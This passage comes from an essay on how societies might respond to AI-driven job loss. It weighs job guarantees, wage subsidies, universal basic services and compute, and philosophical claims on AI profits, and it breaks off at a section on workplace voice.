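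O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to take the tasks people dislike and leave the ones they enjoy, but their own data suggest that it is not doing so. They compared 417 occupations using survey measures of job satisfaction and meaning. When they used a 2013 estimate of what machines could do, the jobs most open to automation tended to be the least satisfying. When they used a 2023 estimate that accounted for language models, this pattern weakened or even reversed. AI now threatens tasks done by teachers and therapists, among others, and O'Neill and colleagues hope to guarantee jobs in education and mental health support. Their plan would therefore need rules about where schools and clinics could use AI, as well as money for wages.

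The worry that life without paid work would lack meaning is weaker than it sounds. O'Neill and colleagues themselves point out that retired people find purpose in care, learning and community life once their identity no longer depends on a job. But retired people had decades of work first, and nobody expects them to have a job, so their example may not apply to a 25-year-old who has never been hired. Productivity gains mostly reach companies as profits, which a government would have to tax before it could pay anyone. O'Neill and colleagues support progressive taxation, but mainly as a remedy for inequality. They also list a basic income among the responses to job losses, along with shorter working hours and free public services.

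### Subsidising wages

Under a wage subsidy, private employers still provide the jobs, and the government pays part of the cost. It can pay the worker, as the United States does through a tax credit for low earners, or pay the firm. The American economist Edmund Phelps proposed paying firms a subsidy for each low-wage, full-time worker they employed, which would shrink as the wage rose. Booker and Watson Coleman's bill includes a tax credit for private employers who hire people from the pilot programme.

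Suppose a warehouse worker adds $14 an hour to a firm's income, and the government wants her to earn $20. The firm pays $14 and the government pays the other $6. The firm decides what she does, so she is probably doing something a customer wants, and officials don't have to invent a task. Some of the money is wasted, because the government also subsidises jobs that would have existed anyway, and some firms will cut their own part of the wage in response to the subsidy.

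AI makes wage subsidies more expensive. If a robot can do the same work for $9 an hour, a firm won't pay a person more than $9, so the subsidy needed for a $20 wage rises to $11. If the robot's cost falls to $1, the government has to pay $19, and the subsidy becomes a job guarantee in which a private company directs the work. Subsidies work best when AI is only slightly cheaper than human workers, and they hardly work when it has made those workers unnecessary.

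### Sharing the hours

Suppose the freight company had five dispatchers working 40 hours a week, and new software cut the work from 200 hours to 120. It could lay off two of them, or it could keep all five for 24 hours each. The second choice would let everyone keep their skills and colleagues, and give them two more free days a week.

The dispute is over pay, because at $30 an hour each dispatcher's weekly wage would fall from $1,200 to $720. To keep it at $1,200, the company would have to pay $50 an hour, and its wage bill would be as high as before it bought the software. Unions would want the company to give up at least part of the saving. Under Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme, the state normally replaces 60% of the take-home pay that workers lose when a firm temporarily cuts their hours. Ignoring tax, that would bring each dispatcher's weekly income to roughly $1,000. But Germany designed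 the scheme for firms that expect business to recover, and the software is permanent, so the state would have to pay the subsidy indefinitely.

A law that shortens everyone's week is riskier. When France cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, most workers kept their monthly pay, so each hour cost employers more. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than those already working slightly less. Workers also aren't interchangeable, so a laid-off dispatcher can't take over the hours a surgeon gives up. Shorter hours make more sense when workers do the same job and productivity has risen enough to cover the higher hourly cost.

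### Jobs created for the worker's sake

In 1988 the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argued that a right to work could be self-defeating. People get self-respect from a job because somebody wants what they produce. If the government creates the job to give them self-respect, and they know it, the job may not provide any.

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal reaches a related view in *Good Work*. He argues that work becomes a genuine good in a person's life when she cares about doing something for others, and that most people want skill and self-realization at work only if they want part of their lives to be about other people's good. He criticises Gheaus and Herzog for giving too little importance to this concern for others. On his view, a job guarantee that offered excellence, community and a good wage, but no real contribution to others, would lack what makes those other goods worth having.

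Suppose the dispatcher's town hires her to plan routes for delivering meals to old people, even though software can produce better routes in a second. She can see that her work isn't needed. If the town instead asks her to phone old people who live alone, find out who has stopped eating and send a driver to them, she is doing work that would otherwise not get done.

Whether someone needs the result of a job matters more than why the job was created. The US government set up the Works Progress Administration (WPA) in 1935 to employ people, and critics accused it of inventing useless tasks. But the WPA also helped to build LaGuardia Airport, which was useful to passengers regardless of why the government had hired the builders. Elster's objection is therefore good against make-work, but weak against a job guarantee in a country that is short of child care. The objection gets stronger as AI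 improves, because officials will find fewer things that only people can do.

Recognition also depends on the programme's dismissal rules and pay. If nobody can lose a guaranteed job, even by never turning up, other people will stop respecting those who do turn up. But if supervisors can dismiss workers, the right to a job has limits, and someone has to decide what happens to those dismissed. Good pay would help, because a unionised job at $25 an hour looks much less like charity than one that pays slightly more than unemployment benefit.

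### People who would rather not have a job

A job guarantee also faces the neutrality objection, since it gives nothing to someone who would rather garden or surf. Gheaus and Herzog reply that existing labour markets favour some ways of life too, because their rules suit people who care mainly about money and have someone else at home to look after the children.

That is a fair reply to people who would leave the market alone, but not to people who would rather give everyone cash. If employing the dispatcher costs the town $22,000 more than her work is worth, a neutral government could offer the same $22,000 to anyone who turned down a guaranteed job. People who wanted the goods of work could take the job, and the gardener could take the money. This would combine a job guarantee with a basic income, and it would cost far more than the guarantee alone, because many people who would never have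 applied for the job would accept the cash.

Without such an offer, officials would decide who got paid by deciding what counted as a job. Two neighbours who each look after their own child earn nothing. If each looked after the other's child under the guarantee, both could earn $25 an hour, although the children would get no more care and would probably rather be with their own parents. A guarantee could also force people to work, if the government stopped other benefits for those who refused a guaranteed job. That would be using hunger to recruit them, which Widerquist objects to.

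### Sharing what is left

In the future that Althorpe and Finneron-Burns assume, machines do most unpaid work too, and people have a secure income. They define work as activity that meets other people's needs, so raising a child counts and jogging doesn't. They argue that people get income, excellence, community and most kinds of meaning from work today only because it takes up so much of their time, and could get them from sport, friendship, religion or politics instead. Those activities can't replace contribution, because it is part of what work is. Building a house for fun wouldn't count as contributing, since robots could provide a house to anyone who really needed one. By the same reasoning, a guaranteed job building houses would pay people without letting them meet anyone's needs.

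Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt that people would miss contributing for long. Contributing matters now because people depend on each other's work, and they think it would matter less if that dependence ended. This may be true for people born into such a world, but it offers little to a dispatcher who has spent fifteen years being useful. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns say that they are not writing about the near future. The case for a job guarantee is strongest between now and then, when many people have lost their jobs but there is still plenty that only people can do.

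Even in the long run, they expect one kind of work to remain, which is caring for people. A machine can feed and wash an old man, but they don't think it can care about him, because it doesn't feel anything. Much of the affection in care comes through practical tasks, such as lifting a nursing home resident, so handing those tasks to machines would remove some of the affection too. Some people may be content with a machine's company, but as long as others want human company, somebody will have to provide it.

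Althorpe and Finneron-Burns fear that women would do most of the care while men enjoyed their leisure. They cite an Australian study of families in which the mother earned the income and the father stayed at home. The fathers did 19 hours of child care a week and the mothers did 21. If having the time were enough, those fathers would have done far more. They therefore suggest compulsory service, in which every adult does a fair share of care, either in the family or for strangers. They admit that this would force some people, but only those who wanted to live off other people's care without giving any.

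Suppose a town of 1,000 adults needs 4,000 hours of this care a week. It could hire 100 full-time carers, or ask every adult for four hours. Gomberg would probably prefer the second plan, because everybody would contribute and nobody would do it all day. But an old woman who wanted 20 hours of company a week would have five visitors instead of one person she knew well, and some of the five would be impatient to leave. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns accept that people might end up with carers who aren't interested in caring. They think only people can do this work because it depends on real concern, which no law can compel, so the problem is worse for their plan than for most kinds of compulsory service.

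The town could pay people to provide care instead of requiring it. In the study, free time alone didn't lead fathers to share care equally, but that doesn't show what men would do for a good wage if there were few other jobs. The town could fund that wage with the income from its machines, choose carers who wanted the work, and see how many men applied before forcing anyone to do it.

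## Guaranteeing services and computing power instead of cash

A town that pays its carers with income from the machines could send one to the old woman who wants 20 hours of company a week, or it could give her the money, which she might spend on train tickets to her sister's. Supporters of universal basic services (UBS) would mostly send the carer, because they want the state to guarantee necessities rather than the money to buy them. Sam Altman's "universal basic compute" would hand out the computing power that runs AI.

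### Which services, and for whom

The Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London published the first British report on universal basic services (UBS) in October 2017 and presented them as an affordable alternative to a citizen's income. *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (Gough, 2020) describes how the plan would add housing, food, transport and information to the schools and health care that Britain already provides. Later versions include child care and adult social care.

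Gough bases the list on a theory of need that he developed with Len Doyal. They argue that everyone needs health, autonomy and the ability to take part in society, and that anyone who lacks them suffers serious harm, whatever she wants. Meeting one need can't make up for neglecting another, so extra lessons don't compensate for a child's hunger. Needs also have a limit, because beyond a certain point more food doesn't make anyone healthier. Gough therefore aims at enough for everyone, which may still leave shares unequal.

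Coote, Kasliwal and Percy (2019), in *Universal Basic Services*, use "universal" to mean that everyone has a right to the services they need, regardless of ability to pay. A basic income reaches everybody every month, but a service reaches only the people who need it. For example, everyone has a right to a hip replacement, but a doctor decides who needs one. Eligibility for other services might depend on age or where someone lives. Coote and colleagues also suggest that rights could depend on residence instead of citizenship. Councils, companies, charities and cooperatives could all run services, while the state would distribute the money, enforce standards and make sure everyone had access.

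### Why services may cost less

A town needs only one network of water pipes, and a public body that buys for everyone can combine purchasing and administration. It pays no dividends and has less reason to sell people things they don't need. Such overselling is a danger in medicine because patients can't easily judge whether an operation is necessary. Coote and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which the United States spent the equivalent of £6,311 a person on health care and Britain £2,777, yet life expectancy was 78.8 years in the United States and 81.4 in Britain. Drug overdoses, shootings and road deaths also shorten American lives, so the comparison can't show how much public provision saves. Coote and colleagues acknowledge that definitive studies are rare.

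Services also cost less than a basic income because most people don't need most of them in any given year. Gough cites an estimate that comprehensive social care would cost about £6 billion a year more than Britain now spends. (He calls this 3% of GDP, but it is about 0.3%.) If the government divided the £6 billion equally among England's 56 million people, each would get about £107 a year, enough for a few hours of care. But a cash benefit that went only to people who needed care would save money in the same way.

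Gough also argues that services reduce inequality. Across 27 rich countries in the late 2000s, public services were worth 76% of the poorest fifth's disposable income and 14% of the richest fifth's. If the richest fifth had five times the income of the poorest, the two groups received services of roughly equal value. Giving everyone an equal share of that value in cash would narrow the gap about as much, so the figures support universal benefits but don't show that services are better than cash.

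### Tobin's argument and the case for cash

The American economist James Tobin gave the best-known argument for distributing some goods more equally than income. In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, Tobin (1970) called this view specific egalitarianism. People may accept large differences in income and still want everyone to have a more equal share of food, medical care or legal help. Michael Walzer later reached a similar conclusion from what each good means to people. Dimand (2003), in an article about Tobin's legacy also titled *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, says Tobin wanted both cash payments to the poor and "non-market egalitarian distributions" of essentials.

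People who prefer cash object to services for two separate reasons. One is that services are wasteful, because they give people things they would not have bought. The other, as *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) explains, is that it demeans people to deny them control over resources that society is willing to give them. The old woman may know that a carer would be good for her and still want to see her sister instead.

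Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses an economic model to show that both sides can be right because they have different goals. Cash is at least as good for the recipient's welfare as a service that costs the same, since she can use it to buy the service. But if the goal is for everyone to get a minimum amount of a service, providing it directly is cheapest. For example, ten hours of care might cost $200. Some people given $200 in cash would buy only four hours and spend the rest on something else, so the government would have to give them more to ensure that they bought ten.

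In the 1977 article *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, Weitzman asks which of the two does better at matching a scarce good to people's needs, and argues that the answer depends on how much needs and incomes vary. Suppose a town has 40 hours of home care a week for four people. Two need 14 hours and two need 6, and each pair has one richer and one poorer member. An equal ration of 10 hours leaves everyone 4 hours from what they need. If the town sells the hours instead, the richer people buy more than they need and the poorer people buy less. If the difference is 2 hours each, the poorer person with high needs gets 12 hours, and the market does better than the ration. If it is 6 hours, she gets only 8, the richer person with low needs gets 12, and the ration does better.

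Weitzman compares average squared errors, which are 16 for the ration and either 4 or 36 for the market. Automation that widened income gaps would strengthen the case for rationing, while a large basic income would weaken it. But Weitzman assumes that officials can't tell who needs what. A good social worker could give two people 14 hours and the others 6, which would do better than both methods. UBS relies heavily on such judgments.

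### A disabled tenant and a healthy homeowner

Suppose a woman who rents her home and uses a wheelchair and a healthy man who owns his house outright each have an income of $16,000 a year. A flat without stairs would cost her $15,000 a year. The government has $12,000 to spend on the two of them. The table shows what each would have left after paying for housing, ignoring the upkeep of his house.

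| | Tenant, in a step-free flat | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| $6,000 in cash each | $7,000 | $22,000 |
| $12,000 towards her flat | $13,000 | $16,000 |

The equal payment leaves the gap between them at $15,000, and the housing service cuts it to $3,000. The tenant could keep more of her money by renting a cheaper flat upstairs, but she might not be able to leave without help. Under Amartya Sen's approach, that is a loss of capability, which doesn't show up in their equal incomes.

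The government could get the same result by giving the tenant the whole $12,000 in cash because of her disability. She could then also choose to move in with a brother who has a spare ground-floor room, and pay him. So the example strongly supports spending according to need, which Van Parijs accepts when he gives disabled people a prior claim on revenue, but it doesn't by itself favour services over cash.

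Services have an advantage when there is nothing suitable to buy. Gough notes that free bus travel is useless to someone with no convenient route. Similarly, if a town has only a few step-free flats, more cash lets one wheelchair user outbid another, whereas a council could convert more flats. Landlords might eventually convert flats too, but land near jobs and hospitals would stay scarce. In Song's model, if people spend less in total on AI-made goods as those goods get cheaper, they have more left to bid for things in fixed supply, such as land, and push up their price. If that happened, part of any cash payment would end up with landlords.

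Vouchers lie between cash and a public flat, because tenants can usually add their own money to rent something better. Kang and Watt (2026) find in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* that allowing people to top up makes no difference to the best policy when those who want most of a good also have the greatest claim to help, as with disability care. Allowing it does matter for housing, where richer people want more. A basic public flat that nobody can upgrade appeals mainly to people who can't afford better. If better-off people can add to a voucher, more of them will use one, and less of the help will reach the poorest.

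This creates a problem for UBS. A low standard helps direct housing to the poor, but Coote and colleagues define "basic" as sufficient, not minimal. If the state offered good flats to everyone, it would have to build for many people who could have housed themselves.

### Is access to AI a necessity?

Coote and colleagues report that some researchers now count internet access, which nobody needed in 1950, as essential for taking part in society. AI could become essential in the same way if schools set work that assumes every child has an AI tutor, or if landlords use AI to write eviction notices that tenants have to answer. A guaranteed basic model would help the child a good deal, but it would help the tenant less if the landlord had a much better one, because in a dispute the quality of each side's help matters relative to the other's. Tobin's argument is therefore stronger for AI in court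 than for AI that plans holidays.

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman raised a broader idea, wondering whether everyone might get a share of the computing power of a future model such as GPT-7. People could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

Altman would let people resell their share of computing power, which makes it a different kind of good from a place at a state school. Nobody can sell a school place, because the point is that the child should go. Weitzman notes that when people may trade ration tickets, buyers and sellers both gain by their own standards, but the goods may not go to those who need them most. If the government wanted every child to have a tutor, it would have to forbid resale, because a family short of rent money could otherwise sell its child's share.

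### Productive power or something to sell

Suppose each person's share of computing power would rent for $100 a month. The dispatcher uses hers to plan routes for three small haulage firms, which pay her $400 in total because she knows the roads and the drivers. The computing power accounts for $100 of that, and the other $300 pays for her work. But if a company with no staff could do the job as well, competition would push the price down towards $100, and she would earn no more by using her share than by renting it out.

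A share of computing power gives people productive power only as long as they can add something to it. Even then, $100 in cash would be as useful as $100 of computing power if they could buy computing time whenever they wanted. The share would be better than cash if providers were short of capacity and served their biggest customers first. Under full automation, nearly everyone would sell their share, making it a basic income whose value depended on the price of computing.

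Economists disagree about what would happen to that price. In one of Song's simulations, better technology lets the same chips do more work while demand stays fixed, and the income from owning computing power falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In another, the supply of chips limits production and people still want more, so the income rises from 446 to 607. Growiec and colleagues expect chips to stay scarce, and families living on computing shares would depend on that forecast being right.

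Governments could also sell the right to build computing power. Growiec and colleagues examine "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the production of robots and computing power. Companies bid for tradable permits, and the state pays the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues point out that this works like a basic income funded by a tax on capital, and that it leaves ownership concentrated. The permit charge would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would pay it before they built anything.

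A government could instead give the permits to citizens. If a cap allowed 1,000 new chips in a country of 1,000 people, and companies would pay $500 for each permit, an auction would raise $500,000, enough to pay everyone $500. If each citizen received a permit and sold it, each would also get $500. But citizens could refuse to sell, and if many did, companies would build fewer chips. Permits would therefore give people a small say in how fast AI grew, though anyone who needed the $500 would find it hard to refuse.

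### Paternalism, bad providers and the power of the state

Gough accepts that officials and academics might claim the authority to decide what other people need. He would have citizens decide together, with advice from experts, as Ireland's citizens' assembly did before the referendum that legalised abortion. This answers the worry about officials well, but it doesn't help someone the assembly outvotes. The old woman's neighbours might choose a lunch club for everyone her age, even though she would still want the train tickets.

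Germany's long-term care insurance avoids some of this by letting people choose between professional care and a smaller cash payment, which they often pass on to a relative. Many take the cash although it is worth less, which suggests that a standard service doesn't suit everyone. Coote (2021), in *Towards a Sustainable Welfare State*, supports an income guarantee alongside UBS and calls cash and services "two sides of the same coin". Most of the disagreement is about how much of each to provide.

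Services can also be bad, and the companies that run them may profit from making them worse. In January 2021, when English schools had closed because of Covid-19, a mother photographed a food parcel that was supposed to replace her child's free lunches for at least a week. She could have bought the contents for about £5. The contractor apologised, and the government brought back supermarket vouchers. Coote and colleagues would answer with tighter regulation, stricter contracts and more public and non-profit providers. These would help, but a parent with a voucher can go to another shop without waiting for a better contract.

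Computing power raises the same problem. If each citizen's share worked only on one company's model, it would be a voucher for that company, which could raise its prices or replace the model with a worse one. The government would also become one of the company's largest customers and might hesitate to regulate it. A share that people could use with any provider would be safer.

The most serious worry is that a state that provides people's homes, food and transport could punish critics by withholding them. Coote and colleagues propose spreading power among local bodies and different kinds of provider, and giving people legal rights to services, though they concede that British law protects such rights weakly. Cash isn't clearly safer, since an official can stop one person's payments more easily than a council can keep one household off the buses. Publicly run AI is more dangerous than public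 transport, however, because a government that ran everyone's assistant could read their questions and influence the answers.

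## Who has a claim on the gains from AI

A share of computing power, a carer's wages and a monthly payment all cost money, and under full automation nearly all of that money would have to come from the people who own the machines. The freight company's shareholders could ask why they owe the dispatcher anything, since their company bought the software from a willing seller and ended her contract lawfully.

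### Nozick's entitlement theory

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of the shareholders' position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under his entitlement theory, people have a right to what they fairly take from nature, and to what they get by gift or voluntary exchange from someone who had a right to it. The state should correct any taking by force or fraud. The resulting distribution can be just even if it is unequal or undeserved.

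Nozick asks us to start from any distribution of wealth we consider fair and imagine a million fans each paying the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else, but Nozick concludes that he is entitled to it because every fan chose to pay. By the same reasoning, if 20 million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, its owners are entitled to the $400 million a month. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people who never bought a ticket can still object, because great wealth gives its owner power over them and their children.

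Nozick also wrote that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor", since someone who pays a third of her wages in tax spends a third of her working week on other people's purposes. Automation weakens this argument, because a tax on income from machines takes none of their owners' working time. The owners can still object that the state is taking their property, but the strength of that objection depends on the strength of their claim to own it.

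### The market case in 2026

Nozick's objection would stand even if redistribution made everyone richer. Most American opponents of UBI and public ownership instead argue that these policies would make people poorer. The R Street Institute, in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, predicts that Sanders's bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. A Hoover Institution article warns that a large UBI would let millions of people never work, depriving everyone else of what those people would have produced.

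The worry about investment is reasonable. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and her stake in the tenth grows to $1.5 billion, so she gains $500 million overall. If the state takes half of every successful company, she is left with $750 million and has lost $250 million. She wouldn't invest if she expected that. But if the state took half of her overall gain, after counting her losses, she would still make $250 million. So the example is a good argument against Sanders's method but a weak one against taxing capital. The worry about lost work becomes weaker as machines become able to do that work.

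Many free-market writers also expect competition to spread the gains. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, recall headlines that said Yahoo had won the search wars, and warn that a government buying stakes in today's leading AI companies could also back the wrong ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* calls for AI's wealth to come through "competitive enterprise and voluntary exchange".

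If only one haulage company has the dispatching software, it can keep the savings. Once its rivals buy the software, they cut prices to win customers, and shippers get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that consumers got most of the rest.

Consumers need an income to benefit from lower prices, though. Output in the toy economy is adjusted for inflation, so it already accounts for cheaper goods, and the income of a household with no capital still falls from 30 units to 7.5. Competition can't push prices below the cost of the chips, land and electricity that production needs. If those stay scarce, their owners will keep much of the gain.

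Conservatives' preferred remedies assume that people will keep earning wages. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, grants that AI is already reducing entry-level hiring in some industries but calls mass unemployment speculative. Richards (2026), in *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, accuses UBI's supporters of believing that an economy contains only a fixed amount of work. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Bandoch and Corinth (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, urged the party to reject a UBI, which they think could cost trillions of dollars a year. They favour work incentives, training and apprenticeships. Their fear of inflation applies mainly to a UBI funded by borrowing, since taxes would reduce spending as the payments increased it.

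The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* proposes fewer occupational licences, lower taxes and an "empowerment account". This would put existing welfare benefits into a single account that families control, and adults who can work would have to do so.

An apprenticeship could help the dispatcher become an electrician while electricians are scarce. Richards is right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but new work supports wages only if people can do it as cheaply as machines. Under full automation, an apprenticeship would prepare her for a job that paid almost nothing, and a work requirement could cut off her benefits for not finding one.

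### Paine and the loss of common land

Nozick's theory makes ownership depend on history. Thomas Paine had already used history in *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, to argue that property owners owe everyone else a payment. He thought uncultivated land belonged to the whole human race, and a farmer who cleared a field owned only the improvement. Because nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, farmers took both, and by his account more than half the people of every nation lost their inheritance. Paine did not blame the current owners, but he thought they owed the community a "ground-rent".

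Paine proposed to collect it by taxing inheritances at 10%, or about 20% when no direct heir survived. William Pitt, the British prime minister, had put England's national capital at £1.3 billion. Paine assumed that a thirtieth of it, about £43.3 million, passed to new owners each year, so the tax would raise about £5.7 million. Everyone would get £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. A couple could buy a cow and some tools with their two £15 payments. The remaining money would support people under 50 who were blind or lame. Rich people would also qualify for the universal payments, because Paine considered the money "not charity but a right".

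The annual revenue would equal about 0.44% of national capital. American households own roughly $180 trillion, so the same rate would raise almost $800 billion a year, or about $2,300 a person. That would help the dispatcher, but she couldn't live on it. Paine gives no calculation for the tenth. He says only that "perhaps" it could not fairly be less or more.

### Whether enough is left for others

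John Locke had argued a century earlier that people could make land their own by working on it, at least if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Nozick accepts a weaker version, under which taking something unowned is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed unowned. For example, if all the water holes in a desert dry up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes.

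Nozick thought that a market economy would easily satisfy the proviso, because private property makes production much more efficient. People who own nothing share in that efficiency mainly by selling their labour. If labour became nearly worthless, a person with no property could be worse off than a hunter on open land, because she could neither earn a living nor live off the land. The proviso would then apply even on Nozick's terms.

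The freight company and its software supplier would owe her nothing in particular. Nozick says explicitly that lowering the value of what people sell by competing with them does not violate the proviso. She is worse off than the hunter because other people own all the land and resources, so the duty falls on all those owners. AI companies, like everyone else, would pay for the land, water and minerals they use.

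The proviso supports only a small payment, because hunters were poor. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Nobody could live on that in Ohio, where people have to pay rent for land that a hunter could use for free, so a fair payment would have to cover the local cost of a very basic life. Left-libertarian philosophers such as Hillel Steiner argue for more, because they think everyone has a claim to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Van Parijs thought that taxing those resources would raise very little, but the tax could raise a great deal if automation made energy and land the main things in short supply.

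### Inherited knowledge

Paine would tax money and goods as well as land. He argued that someone alone on an island can't get rich, so people with large fortunes owe part of them to the society that made their wealth possible.

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, tried to estimate society's contribution to income in a reply to Van Parijs in *Boston Review*. He compared rich and poor countries and concluded that about 90% of income in the rich ones comes from social capital, mainly stored knowledge such as technology and the skills of organising and governing. He thought a flat income tax of 90% could be morally fair, but he suggested 70%. Half the revenue would pay for all existing government programmes, and the other half would pay for a yearly grant of about $8,000 a person, or perhaps $15,000 in today's money.

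If nobody changed their behaviour, Simon's tax would raise 210 units in the toy economy after near-full automation. Half would pay for government, and each household would receive 52.5 from the rest. The poorer household would have 63.3 units after tax instead of 36, and the richer one 131.7 instead of 264. Simon doubted people would work much less, because he thought they cared more about how their income compares with their neighbours' than about how much they keep. He admitted that only experiments could settle this.

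Gar Alperovitz and Daly, in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, also cite estimates of about 90%. The economist Robert Solow calculated that technical change, broadly defined, accounted for nearly 90% of American productivity growth from 1909 to 1949. William Baumol attributed nearly 90% of current GDP to innovation since 1870. An engineer today is no smarter than one a century ago but can use solutions found in the hundred years between them. In an interview with James Lardner in *Unjust Deserts*, Alperovitz pointed out that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day, so the world would have had telephones without Bell.

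The 90% figure doesn't show who earned what. Suppose a baker sells $100 of cakes a day using her grandmother's recipe and would sell $10 of plain bread without it. Losing the recipe would reduce sales by $90, and losing the baker would reduce them by $100. Those losses add up to more than $100, so we can't use them to divide the $100 between the recipe and the baker. Inherited knowledge also differs from land. Unlike a farmer who fences a field, an engineer who uses calculus doesn't keep others from using it.

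But the argument does weaken the claim that rich people deserve everything the market pays them. Nozick could accept this, because he thinks people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. The argument works better against someone who defends a fortune as the reward for a unique contribution.

The argument gives no special reason to make AI companies public, because dentists, farmers and carmakers also depend on inherited knowledge. Simon would therefore tax all income. Alperovitz and Daly would raise taxes on inheritances, top incomes and windfall profits, and might add a yearly 2% tax on the wealth of the richest 5% of households. They told Lardner that this money could pay for grants to replace student loans. They also doubted that Bill Gates would have given up on Microsoft if he had expected to keep $25 billion instead of over $50 billion. That is probably true of Gates, but less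 so of an investor whose one success has to cover the losses from nine failures.

### What millions of people wrote

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders singles out AI because, he says, AI companies fed people's books, songs, code and conversations into their models without permission or payment. He calls this theft from millions of people, and calls accumulated human knowledge a "public resource" more valuable than oil. The two claims support different payments. If a company stole a novelist's books, it owes the novelist, and even Nozick would want the state to correct the wrong. But if the books were a public resource, everyone has a claim, including people who never wrote anything.

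The claim that AI companies stole the work they trained on has had some success in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the payment was for the piracy and gives no claim to most people who have posted online.

The comparison with oil is weaker because Norway and Alaska already controlled their oil, as the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* points out. Sanders could reply that states control oil only because laws give them that control, as when Norway claimed its seabed in 1963. But Norway did so before anyone had found oil there, whereas AI companies already have shareholders. Also, unlike oil, a poem isn't used up when a model learns from it.

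Sanders doesn't explain why the public's share should be exactly half. Simon's estimate would support a larger share, and a fee for using people's writing would probably come to much less. The bill also covers companies that make their money from chips and data centres and may never have trained a model on anyone's work. And if AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, it is hard to see why only Americans should receive the dividends. Sanders's other reason for public ownership, that a few billionaires shouldn't control such a powerful technology, doesn't depend on whose work trained the models.

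### Paying for data as labour

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl propose paying people for the data they supply, as employers pay for work. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier points out that translation software depends on huge numbers of sentences that human translators wrote, yet the translators receive nothing when the software uses their work. In 2018 he and Weyl suggested that a family of four might eventually earn $20,000 a year from its data.

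Paying people for the training text they wrote would give them unequal amounts. Suppose AI companies paid $10 billion a year, by the word, to the people who wrote 10 trillion words of training text. A novelist who wrote a million of those words would get $1,000 a year, someone who posted 20,000 would get $20, and someone who wrote none would get nothing. If the companies instead divided the money equally among all Americans, each would get about $29. Paine thought people should share natural property equally, but not property they had made, because they never contribute to it in the same proportion.

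Payment by the word could still be unfair, since a page from a rare medical journal may teach a model more than a thousand restaurant reviews. Paying for what each person adds would be worse for most people, because a model that lost any one person's posts would work just as well, though it might hardly work at all if it lost everyone's. Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner therefore suggested data unions, which could threaten to withhold many people's data at once. A union would have little power over text that companies had already copied, but it could bargain over new data.

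The dispatcher's claim is stronger than most. If the freight company's software learned from fifteen years of her decisions, she is easy to identify and her data would be hard to replace. If the software saved the company $60,000 a year and she received a tenth, she would get $6,000 a year. Her neighbour, who never worked as a dispatcher, would get nothing. The company might owe her less each year as the software learned from routes it had planned itself and from roads opened since she left.

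## Does an income protect people from the power of others?

Even if the freight company paid the dispatcher for what its software learned from her, its drivers would now take their orders from that software. Suppose the manager who runs it can assign a month of overnight runs to any driver who complains. He has never done it, but the drivers are careful about what they say to him. Philip Pettit would call them dominated, because the manager holds unchecked power over them. Republican philosophers agree that the drivers have a complaint, but some would give them the means to leave, while others would give them a say in how the company treats them.

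### Leaving as a check on bosses

The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses exit and voice in a 1970 book. Pettit has defended a basic income partly because workers who can't afford to quit have to put up with a great deal. The political theorist Robert Taylor (2016), in *Exit Left*, treats exit as the main protection against domination at work. If drivers can easily move to another haulage company, the owners will restrain a manager who punishes complaints, because otherwise they will lose good drivers. A credible threat to leave may be enough to have this effect. It also strengthens voice, because a manager who ignores a complaint from someone who might resign risks losing that worker. Drivers who would never leave benefit too, as long as the manager can't tell who they are.

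Even a partial basic income would give a driver who quits more time to look for another job. If he needs $1,500 a month and has $1,800 in savings, he can last about five weeks without an income, or two months if he receives $600 a month. Unemployment insurance often excludes people who resign, but a basic income would continue whatever his reason for leaving.

Making it slightly easier to quit can leave the drivers who stay with less protection from their manager. The drivers with the best prospects leave first, and they may be the ones the manager was most reluctant to offend. Hirschman saw something similar when richer families left public schools. Taylor proposes making it easy for those with the worst prospects to leave too, through a basic income, capital grants, better information about jobs and strict antitrust law.

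Taylor opposes works councils, support for unions and most regulation of working conditions, because they give officials and representatives power that they can abuse. A union official who dislikes a driver might refuse to pursue his grievance. That does happen, but the union's members can usually vote out an official, which drivers can't do to their manager.

### A say in running the workplace

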